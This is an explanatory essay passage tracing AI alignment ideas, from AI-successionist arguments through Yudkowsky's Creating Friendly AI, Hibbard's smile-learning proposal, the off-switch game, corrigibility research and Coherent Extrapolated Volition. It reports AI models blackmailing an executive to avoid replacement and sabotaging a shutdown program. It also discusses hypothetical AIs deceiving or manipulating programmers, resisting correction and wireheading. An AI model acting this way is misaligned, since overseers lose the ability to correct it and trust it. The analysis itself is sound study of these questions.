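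The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) had already made a more demanding moral argument. He argued that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, without sacrificing much themselves, they ought to do so and let those beings replace humanity. He assumed that the creators could choose the beings' psychological traits, which is the point in dispute. The argument also requires the machines to be conscious, because a being that feels nothing cannot have a better or worse life.

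Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who organised a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, makes both conditions explicit. He wants AI researchers to aim for a "worthy successor", words Moravec had used in 1993. He means a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He doubts that a race between companies would produce this kind of mind, so he favours international coordination to prevent such a race.

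Other people in the industry describe the change as an escape from biology. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley, where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He thought they were lucky to be born when people could simply upload their minds instead. Moravec and Minsky expressed the same hope. A guest later paraphrased the host's remark, and a single remark doesn't show how many people share that hope.

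Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to explain why such ideas appeal to people in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He suggested that people who build AI and believe it might end humanity find relief from their discomfort in a philosophy that makes the end seem noble or inevitable. He expected such ideas to spread for that reason, whether or not they were true. His explanation may well be right about some people, but it cannot settle whether they are mistaken, just as Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm and later fear cannot settle what a superintelligence would want. Faggella's version holds up best against this explanation, because he admits that a successor could be unworthy. Anyone who admits this needs a way to give a machine good values and make them last, as does anyone who wants humanity to survive.

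## How Creating Friendly AI (2001) meant to keep a machine benevolent

*Creating Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's first full design for giving a machine good values and making them last. In September 2000 he had planned only a small paper. By April 2001 the draft ran to 740 kilobytes of text, more than twice the length of the work on AI design it was meant to accompany, according to his announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). Version 1.0 came out that June.

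Yudkowsky thought the programmers were almost certain to make mistakes about ethics, and a very capable machine would act on those mistakes. So instead of listing the actions of a good machine, he wanted to build one that would look for those mistakes and want to correct them. In his terms, a machine's moral opinions are its Friendship content, its ability to learn about ethics is Friendship acquisition, and whatever makes it want to learn is Friendship structure. He considered structure the only one of these problems unique to Friendly AI, and most of the document is about it.

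### Planning for the worst case

In Creating Friendly AI, Yudkowsky argued that a designer concerned with safety should assume that the AI will rewrite itself without help and become superintelligent within weeks or hours. The designer should also assume that it will have its own nanotechnology, and so no need to trade or cooperate with anyone, that it could hide its thoughts if it tried, and that its programmers have misunderstood something fundamental about ethics. Yudkowsky thought that futurists were making a cautious forecast, not a cautious safety assumption, when they supposed that AI would improve slowly and need human help. For a toll bridge, the cautious forecast of revenue is that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while the cautious assumption for its strength is that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

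He also thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome, but his argument for preparing did not depend on that. He argued that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of a machine that decides the fate of billions of people matters as much as the certainty of one that controls traffic for a few million.

These assumptions rule out most of the obvious safeguards. An off switch works only while people can reach it, and a false belief planted in the machine works only until the machine discovers the truth. Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Safeguards could still be useful, but only if the AI agreed that they were needed and helped to maintain them.

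### Why a designed mind need not be selfish

Yudkowsky argued that resentment, selfishness and the urge to hit back are products of human evolution, and that a machine would not have them unless someone put them there. This was his reply to the objection that such a plan was hopeless because a powerful machine would resent its makers.

Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine punching an AI on the nose. A human's pulse would race and his fists would clench before he had thought about it. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. With more experience of people, it might ask its programmers whether the punch served some purpose, and then politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Before it could decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker saw it as a single opponent rather than a collection of programs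 and memory chips, and that people attack less often when they expect retaliation.

Yudkowsky argued that even if the AI learned that retaliation sometimes works, it would have no reason to turn the tactic into an instinct. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so people have no time to reason about each blow. An AI running on a processor with two billion cycles a second could recheck its reasons every time with almost no delay. An instinct would be slightly faster, but it would also make the AI retaliate when doing so defeated its purposes.

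He explained selfishness in a similar way. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produces minds whose goals centre on the individual. A machine without this history would have no self-interest to suppress. Selection also distorts people's beliefs about themselves. When several people want to lead a tribe and their listeners are good at detecting lies, a candidate who sincerely but wrongly believes that he would lead best can make the grandest promises without lying. People therefore evolved to overrate their own fitness for power, whereas an AI would be no more likely to overrate itself than to overrate anything else.

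This is a convincing case against the vengeful robots of films, but it does not show that a designed mind would be harmless, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He listed several "convergent subgoals", aims that would serve almost any supergoal, and one of them was turning all the matter in the solar system into computers. Omohundro later developed the idea of convergent subgoals much further.

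The case also assumes that programmers build the mind piece by piece. Companies now train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models learn human ways of arguing and behaving from it. In June 2025, Anthropic reported testing 16 models in invented office scenarios. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an executive who was about to have them replaced. These models did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of people who did. It is hard to tell whether they were imitating characters in stories or reasoning from the goals in the scenario, and Yudkowsky's argument covers neither case.

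### Subgoals without a life of their own

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI's only ultimate goal is Friendliness. Curiosity, self-improvement and everything else are subgoals, valued only for what the AI expects them to contribute to it. In one of his examples, an outcome is worth 14.81 points and a step has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the step is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29 points. If the AI learns that the outcome is worth only 10.06, the step's value falls to 8.35. A subgoal in this design disappears as soon as its purpose is gone, whereas a person who has saved all his life for retirement may go on hoarding money when he is old.

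The AI would drop subgoals that didn't work, without needing pain to teach it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to produce a loud noise, worth 100 points, and has noticed during a storm that flashes of light come before thunder. It is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause the noise. If they do, a flash should work 95 times in 100. The AI flashes its computer monitor, which uses up 1 point, and hears nothing. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to about 17 per cent. After a second failure, its confidence is 1 per cent. The expected gain from another flash is then slightly less than the point it would use up, so the AI stops.

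An AI can also keep a subgoal through many failures if it expects them. If the programmers tell the AI, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity succeeds once in a thousand attempts but is then very valuable, it takes 1,694 fruitless attempts to lower that confidence to 90 per cent.

Friendliness does not have to overrule the other goals in this system. The AI would have no reason to improve itself in a way that harmed people, because doing so would have no value under its goals. But this only makes the AI serve its supergoal more faithfully, so if the supergoal is wrong, every subgoal will be wrong too.

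### The supergoal as a hypothesis

If programmers simply defined an AI's goal and later told it that the goal was a mistake, it would have no reason to agree, because the goal would be correct by the only standard it had. It would learn only that someone might be about to change the goal, and it would have a reason to prevent this, because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved.

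Yudkowsky instead proposed "external reference semantics". According to a summary of the document on the Alignment Forum, this scheme treats the AI's supergoals as hypotheses about Friendliness that can be wrong or incomplete. What the programmers say is evidence about Friendliness and does not define it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

Consider an AI that manages a city's traffic. It is 90 per cent sure that its goal should be to make journeys as fast as possible, and a programmer objects. Suppose the AI thinks that programmers would object 90 per cent of the time if the goal were wrong, and 1 per cent of the time if it were right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is wrong is now

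(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91.

One remark has cut the AI's confidence in its goal from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent. Yudkowsky's own calculation concerned a subgoal. His AI starts out 90 per cent sure that curiosity does not lead to discoveries, but becomes 99.9 per cent sure that it does after a programmer says so. The change is so large because this AI puts the chance of a programmer making such a statement in error at only one in ten thousand.

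What the AI does next also depends on what it could lose. Suppose that pursuing fast journeys gains 10 points if that is the right goal and loses 50 if it is not, while stopping gains nothing. Before the objection, carrying on has an expected value of 4 points. The table shows what happens after the objection, for different estimates by the AI of how often programmers object to a goal that is right.

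| Chance of a mistaken objection | Confidence in the goal afterwards | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | −49.9 |
| 1% | 9% | −44.5 |
| 20% | 67% | −10 |
| 50% | 83% | 0 |

An AI that put the chance of a mistaken objection at 20 per cent would still think that its goal was probably right, but it would stop because a one-in-three chance of serious harm outweighs the likely benefit. The programmers can therefore stop the AI without convincing it that its goal is wrong. But if the AI begins completely certain of its goal, an objection cannot raise the probability that the goal is wrong above zero, no matter how much the AI trusts its programmers. A goal fixed by definition has the same effect.

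The method thus depends on the AI's opinion of its programmers. Yudkowsky acknowledged an "unfortunate circularity", since the programmers would also tell the AI how reliable they were. He pointed out that the AI could check this against their record. If one in five of their statements labelled "99 per cent certain" turned out to be false, the AI would learn to read the label as 80 per cent. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate to an AI, even when they were frightened.

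### Tracing goals back to their causes

Programmers can give honest answers and still be wrong. In a June 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that a team with different moral beliefs should arrive at the same kind of AI if it followed the same strategy. To meet this standard, the AI has to learn why people hold their moral opinions as well as what those opinions are.

Yudkowsky called the underlying reasons "shapers". He illustrated them with an invented planet whose inhabitants are bitterly divided over which side of the road to drive on, though both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that merely copied its programmers would inherit their party's position, but one that traced the position back to the wish to prevent accidents could study the accident figures and choose the safer side, whichever party had built it. Moral opinions may have several layers of shapers. Someone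 may object to a particular injustice because they believe in equality, and that belief may come from a more basic sense that similar cases deserve similar treatment. "Anchors" were supposed to let the AI absorb principles that the programmers had without being aware of them. Yudkowsky named the scheme "shaper/anchor semantics".

However, an opinion can also come from prejudice or tiredness, and an AI's goal can come from a typing error. "Causal validity semantics" was meant to let the AI tell valid causes from extraneous ones. Suppose a stray particle of radiation flips one bit in the AI's memory and changes its goal. An AI that accepted whatever was in its memory would defend the new goal. Yudkowsky's AI would check how the goal had got there, find that nobody had intended it, and restore the old one. The same reasoning was supposed to cover mistakes in the AI's basic design, so that a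 badly built AI could tell its programmers, "Hey, you should have built me this way."

The 2002 message contains a sample conversation between a programmer and an AI named Aileen. The programmer teaches Aileen that if its programmers are horrified by what it is doing, it should assume for now that they are right, because people can probably repair the damage later if it wrongly gives way, but probably not if it wrongly refuses. Aileen objects that in a real crisis it would conclude from its basic principles that it was right, and those principles would override this rule. The programmer answers that if Aileen really has seen a mistake, it will probably still be able to see it after giving way. Aileen says that it can now represent the rule, but adds that if programmers start contradicting what they taught it about recognising errors just to get its agreement, they are probably the ones who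 are wrong.

Aileen's objection is a good one, and the programmer's answer does not resolve it. An AI whose principles are mistaken may also be mistaken about which errors people can repair. The reasoning in Aileen's last remark would protect an AI against someone who stole it and tried to retrain it, but it would also give an AI that had misunderstood its first lessons a reason to resist correction.

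### Injunctions and wisdom tournaments

A young AI might not understand enough to foresee the harm its actions could do, so Yudkowsky added injunctions, which are rules that the AI follows even when its own calculation favours an exception. Similarly, some travellers always leave for the airport half an hour early, even when they expect no delay. They usually waste the half hour, but missing a flight would be much worse, and they cannot foresee everything that might go wrong.

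An ethical injunction allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. Yudkowsky's example is that the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Suppose an AI would conclude a hundred times that deception was justified and be right once. If it always told the truth, it would make one mistake instead of ninety-nine.

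Yudkowsky did not want a very advanced AI to be bound forever by the rule against deceiving its programmers, but an AI that decides it is mature enough to deceive them has probably gone wrong. He suggested that the rule might lapse once the AI was far more intelligent than any human. He thought this safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overrate itself whenever a rule became inconvenient. The exception therefore relies on his claim that machines lack the human bias in their own favour, and it fails if they learn that bias from people.

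If programmers prevent every mistake, the AI will have no practice in recovering from one. "Wisdom tournaments" were meant to provide this practice safely by simulating errors. In 2002, Yudkowsky also proposed testing a copy of the AI on secure hardware until it failed, then teaching the AI what it would have needed to know to avoid the failure. Eventually the AI might refuse to let anyone switch off most of its moral knowledge for such a test, and would have to imagine the result instead. He presented this refusal as a sign of strength, though it would be alarming in an AI with the wrong values.

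### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

Yudkowsky named several ways a design might fail. In "wireheading", the AI starts to value a sign of success, such as a counter in its memory, more than success itself. He argued that a well-designed AI would judge this prospect by its present goals and see a future full of high counter readings as a malfunction. In "autonomic blindness", the AI does something disastrous through thousands of tiny decisions, each too small to set off a check. In "habituation", the AI keeps using a shortcut after it has stopped being useful. For example, someone asks an AI for the time every day between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening, then one day asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "six-thirteen" out of habit.

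People often asked him about another failure, the "subgoal stomp", in which the AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. For example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into a computer and kills everyone. Bostrom used a similar example a year later.

This could happen to a Friendly AI only through carelessness, by failing to think far enough ahead to notice the consequences. Yudkowsky thought the AI could use simple warning signs, such as the amount of matter a plan would affect, to decide when to think harder. He also argued that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so was unfriendly, though he admitted that relying on greater intelligence to prevent such mistakes was not the "conservative" assumption. He expected researchers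 to see many small mistakes of this kind in the laboratory long before a fatal one. This expectation fits poorly with his own worst case, in which the AI goes from the laboratory to superintelligence within hours.

The catastrophe is much more likely if the programmers make the proof a supergoal, as the builders did in Bostrom's version. For the programmers, the proof is only a subgoal: they want it so that someone can read it, and they would not sacrifice six billion lives to get it. If they give the AI the goal without these reasons, it will have no grounds for sparing anyone. Yudkowsky observed that people who worry about controlling AI often propose this mistake because a simple, unconditional command seems harder to evade.

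Yudkowsky tested his ideas against an extreme case, the Sysop scenario, in which a Friendly superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing or altering someone without permission would be physically impossible, and people would otherwise live as they liked. He used the scenario to show how much power a Friendly AI might have to hold without abusing it, and did not make it part of the AI's goals.

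### What the design left out

In the 2002 message, Yudkowsky said he was "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that if he could imagine something going wrong with the AI, the AI should be able to recognise it as wrong too. But the parts of the design meant to guarantee this were the least developed.

Bayes' rule can only compare hypotheses that somebody has written down. The traffic example has two, that the goal is right and that it is wrong. A real AI would need a vast range of possible goals and, for each one, the probability of every remark a programmer might make if that goal were right. *Creating Friendly AI* gives no method for producing these goals and probabilities. The evidence could also mislead the AI. "Friendliness is what serves people" and "Friendliness is what makes programmers say they approve" both predict that programmers will praise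 good actions. An AI that settled on the second would have a reason to manipulate its programmers into saying they approve.

Yudkowsky relied on causal validity to exclude such mistakes, but the AI would need a standard for deciding which causes were valid. If the programmers provide the standard, it may contain the errors it is supposed to detect. If the AI works it out, something has to ensure that it does so correctly. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that kept checking its principles against one another, a process he called renormalization, would settle on a single answer or a small enough range of answers. He gave reasons for hoping this, but no proof, and a set of principles can be consistent and still be bad.

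At the time, Yudkowsky did not think mathematics would help much. He held that any thinking simple enough to formalise was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He believed that his account of learning from failure was mathematically consistent, but wrote that he "can't be bothered to prove this result", and offered to name anyone who proved or disproved it. His autobiographical posts of 2008 describe how he came to believe in the early 2000s that Friendly AI required an exact, mathematical understanding that his earlier work lacked. By 2004 he had also replaced his account of what the AI should aim at. He gave up the architecture, but other researchers later developed its central idea, that a machine should be uncertain about its own goal.

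### Goal uncertainty since 2015

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues put that idea into mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The robot has to learn this from what the person does, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask.

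In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same researchers worked out when such a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose a robot has a plan with a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing her 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If the robot waits and the owner allows the plan only if it is good for her, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's own goal therefore leads it to leave the switch alone, as Yudkowsky had wanted.

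The result depends on how much the robot doubts its plan and how much it trusts its owner. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better by ignoring her if *e* is above 0.4. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its plan would wait only for an owner who was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. An AI that keeps learning will become surer of its plans, so this protection is likely to weaken as it becomes more capable.

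Yudkowsky became a critic of this approach. In an essay on the website Arbital, he described the "problem of fully updated deference". Once an AI has learned everything that people's reactions can teach it, a further objection gives it no new information, and it will do whatever scores best on the goals it still considers possible. This may be harmless if the AI has learned correctly. But Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error can leave such an AI confident in the wrong goal and unwilling to shut down, which is when people most need to be able to correct it.

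In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, had already looked for a way to design an AI that would accept correction whatever it believed about its goals. One method they examined adjusts the AI's score so that it expects the same score whether it is shut down or carries on. The AI then has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to give one to any new AI it builds. None of the methods met all their requirements, and no later proposal has been generally accepted as a solution.

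Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2016 papers, made uncertainty about human preferences a central principle of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). For a long time, the mathematics was practical only for small problems. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. The assistant had to choose among more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This was a large technical advance, but a wrong guess in Minecraft wastes only a few blocks, and the assistant had no reason to resist its users.

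Commercial AI models do not generally work this way. The usual method turns human ratings into a single score and trains the model to raise it, so the model keeps no explicit record of how uncertain its goal is. Developers try to make their models accept correction mainly through further training and written principles. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to give human oversight priority over its broader ethical judgement for now. Anthropic's reason, almost the same one that Yudkowsky's programmer gave Aileen, is that training may have left the model with mistaken values that nobody has noticed.

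Tests have shown that a written instruction can help but isn't reliable. In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of simple problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

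## From smiling faces to extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* proposed an architecture that was supposed to let a machine correct its goal, but it did not say what the corrected goal should be. That difficulty is behind the third premise of the divergence argument. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought a machine could learn a good goal from people's faces and voices.

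### Machines that love people

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted these machines to love all humans unconditionally. He rejected rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In his proposal, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's expressions, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate values. These values reinforce behaviour that makes people happy and discourage behaviour that makes them unhappy. The machines also learn to predict future happiness so that they can plan for it.

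Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, since that would raise the average. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it most.

On the SL4 mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this goal too. The machine would seem to work well until it could replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would come to associate happiness with loving families, food, freedom and friends. A baby begins by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and its love for its mother grows out of these simple values. But the baby has a human brain, which evolved to turn early pleasures into love. A machine could learn that friends and freedom make people happy and still treat this only as information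 about how to produce smiles.

Hibbard revised the design in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). He now thought it safer for the machine to keep learning what happiness looks like, because the world would change. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first set recognised it. The machine would give great weight to long-term happiness and more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It might also keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible score, so that it would gain nothing by killing miserable people.

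This last safeguard could cause a new problem. Suppose that happiness runs from −10 to 10, and that someone lives for 80 years at a level of 8, which adds 640 points. If the machine then counts the person at −10 for every year after death, those points are cancelled after 64 years, so a machine that planned over centuries and could not prevent death would have a reason to prevent births.

### The tiny smiling faces

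In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI for a 2008 book about global catastrophic risks. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a machine built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with crude neural networks, assumed a poor implementation and ignored the 2004 revision. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

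Yudkowsky replied that the code is the machine and determines what counts as success for it, so there is no separate machine that could look over the code and reject it for doing the wrong thing. Early on, the machine could not make molecular smileys, so nobody would have taught it that they did not count. Once it could make them, it would make so many that they would outweigh any frowns from its makers.

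In a second message, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smile. A machine needs only the pictures to tell them apart, but it also needs information about a person to sort them as that person would. He imagined training a machine on 15 pictures, with three human smiles marked as good and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. Once the machine has grown more intelligent, it must sort 18 new items, including human smiles, smileys, galaxies and tiny factories. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide them into good and bad, and the training pictures do not strictly rule out any of them. A learning program will favour simple rules, but "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" are both simple, and both fit all 15 training pictures.

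He thought the two-layer design had the same weakness, because a machine that learned to value human agreement might value tiny loudspeakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, because the machine in the scenario isn't confused about which objects are people. But the scenario's likelihood also matters, and a thought experiment with 15 pictures cannot show that learning from rewards is "invariably fatal", as Yudkowsky had claimed in 2003. Trainers could include smileys, dolls and loudspeakers among the bad examples. That would deal with the cases they had thought of, but the machine would still judge all others by whatever rule it had learned.

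Hibbard moved some way towards his critic. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about machines whose instructions leave out social norms, and listed MIRI as one of his own two affiliations. He still wanted machines to learn human values statistically, because he believed that people could not adequately describe those values in rules. But to guard against machines that change people to make them easier to please, he now proposed judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. For example, people's values today could be used to judge whether drugging everyone next year would be good, however contented it made them.

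### Choosing the wrong goal and building the wrong machine

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter distinguishes two ways that well-meaning builders can fail. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so even complete success would not help anyone. His example is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, believing that communism will make people happy. In a technical failure, they choose a good goal but build a machine that does something else.

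He illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs correctly, but it does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

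*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's origins, concludes that it probably never happened, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 text that already calls it a legend. The details also vary, and in other versions the network learns the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. But neural networks do make this kind of mistake. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital system an image came from. This was a useful clue because pneumonia was far more common among the images from one hospital than among the others. The networks often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

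A machine that learns from smiles could fail in either of two ways. If its trainers aim for human smiles and it learns that goal correctly, it might paralyse everyone's face into a permanent grin. The trainers would have chosen the wrong goal, because they cared about smiles only as signs of happiness. If they aim for happy people but the machine learns to value anything with two eyes and a curved mouth, it might fill the galaxy with smileys. More varied training examples might prevent this second failure, but they would not help trainers who had misunderstood what people want.

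### Why a moral theory makes a poor goal

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who both worked for the Singularity Institute, argued against programming an AI with the best moral theory philosophers have developed over the centuries. They imagined a genie that promises to return in fifty years, when people must give it a set of moral principles. It will then use its enormous power to enforce them throughout the universe, exactly as worded.

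If people tell the genie to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If they tell it to minimise suffering, it can painlessly kill everything that suffers. If they ask it to satisfy as many desires as possible, it can rewire people to desire things that are easy to supply. A list of rules does no better, because rules conflict and leave cases out.

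Muehlhauser and Helm showed that few people who find one of these moral theories attractive would want a machine to carry it out literally. In ordinary life, a person who accepts a moral theory also has common sense and affection for others, and ignores the theory's stranger consequences. Muehlhauser and Helm did not refute any of the theories, because a convinced utilitarian could accept the universe of blissful minds and say that people's distaste for it is a prejudice.

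Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2004 about builders who want to give a machine ten commandments. If human psychology has 245 separate drives and the builders manage to copy ten of them, the machine will still ignore the other 235. It may, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. His later essay on the fragility of value developed this argument.

People also cannot just write down their values more carefully, because they know them imperfectly. Muehlhauser and Helm cited an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the men did not notice and readily explained why they preferred it. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, concluded that builders should make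 a system to discover what goals people would want after reflection, rather than program in any particular moral theory. Yudkowsky had proposed such a system six years earlier.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky set out this proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He began with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. A helper who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him.

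To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky named four, asking what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. More knowledge leads Fred to the right box, and faster thinking might show him an easier way to get what he is after. To illustrate the wish to be a better person, Yudkowsky supposed that Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and claims to be protecting others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include the murder. Yudkowsky included growing up together because people form their values by living and arguing with one another, and a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

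The AI would have to predict all this, and Yudkowsky named three things that could make its predictions less useful. Spread is unpredictability, since the AI may be unable to tell whether someone would end up wanting a banana. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with it at a short distance, need a long education first at a medium distance, and find it incomprehensible at a long distance.

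Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a simple majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

In an invented example, three neighbours live beside a marsh. Ana wants to drain it because she thinks it gives her children fever. Ben wants to flood it to make a fishing lake, and Chloe wants to leave it alone because she loves the birds. Each opposes the other two plans. But the fever comes from the well that all three share, and the marsh water is too acidic for fish. The table shows what they would want if they knew this and had talked it over for a few years.

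| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the well? | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly |
| Drain or flood the marsh? | No wish either way | Mildly against | Strongly against |
| Build a mill beside it? | Yes, strongly | Unpredictable | Strongly against |

The AI cleans the well because that is the wish on which the neighbours most clearly agree, though none of them asked for it. It also keeps the marsh from being drained or flooded, since one neighbour cares about it a great deal and the others no longer have a reason to change it. It leaves the decision about the mill to the neighbours, because two strong wishes conflict and Ben's is spread out.

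The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined that people's distant future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, a young AI would set the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way.

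### An initial step

Yudkowsky called this procedure an "initial dynamic" rather than a permanent government. Its main task would be to find out what process people would prefer in its place. Depending on humanity's extrapolated volition, that could be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. In a mailing-list message from the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that running the AI, if it worked, would be a way of carrying out humanity's volition, including any decision to replace the program, and that the AI would not be a separate servant trying to satisfy that volition.

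Yudkowsky did not give each person a separate machine to follow their own extrapolated wishes, because a collective process could split into individual ones, but individual processes would have no way to make the joint decision to become collective. Any mistake in the rules for how they interacted would be permanent. The same caution led him to revise the essay two days after writing it. He decided that the rules about balancing agreement and disagreement might belong to a pleasant future society instead of the starting process, because a requirement to compromise on everything could make it too hard to replace a bad starting process with a better one.

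He also refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. To test his own fairness, he asked what advice he would give to terrorists building a superintelligence who sincerely wanted to avoid a disaster. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to include all of humanity, so he had to follow that advice himself. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted result and either approve it or turn the machine off. The judge could not edit the result, since that would amount to taking over the world.

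### Whose wishes, and do they agree?

Yudkowsky wanted to begin with all the people alive at the time and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. If humans turned out not to care about chimpanzees even after reflection, the chimpanzees would have no say. Infants raise a different problem, because a six-month-old whose volition was extrapolated from its own mind alone might never come to want to be an ordinary human adult. Yudkowsky expected other people's wishes to guide its development.

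A majority might also be cruel. He considered that only 20 per cent of people might be nice after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture minds, because such a rule would not harm the people voting for it. He called this "a real possibility" and had no remedy except the Last Judge. The judge's task would be difficult, because even a good future is likely to contain something shocking. Many Americans of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from the America of 2000 because it permitted interracial marriage.

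The hope that wishes will converge rests on the idea that many disagreements come from ignorance, poor reasoning or impulses that people would like to lose. Yudkowsky added that the hatreds of feuding sides tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, would reinforce each other. This is plausible for feuds, but love can also divide people. Two religious communities devoted to the same holy site may both want to control it without hating each other. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the plan's main problems that human values may not converge and that the plan would be very difficult to implement. The plan allows for partial failure, since the AI would act only where wishes agreed. If they agreed on little more than avoiding extinction, that would still be enough to prevent the worst outcome, though not to describe a good future.

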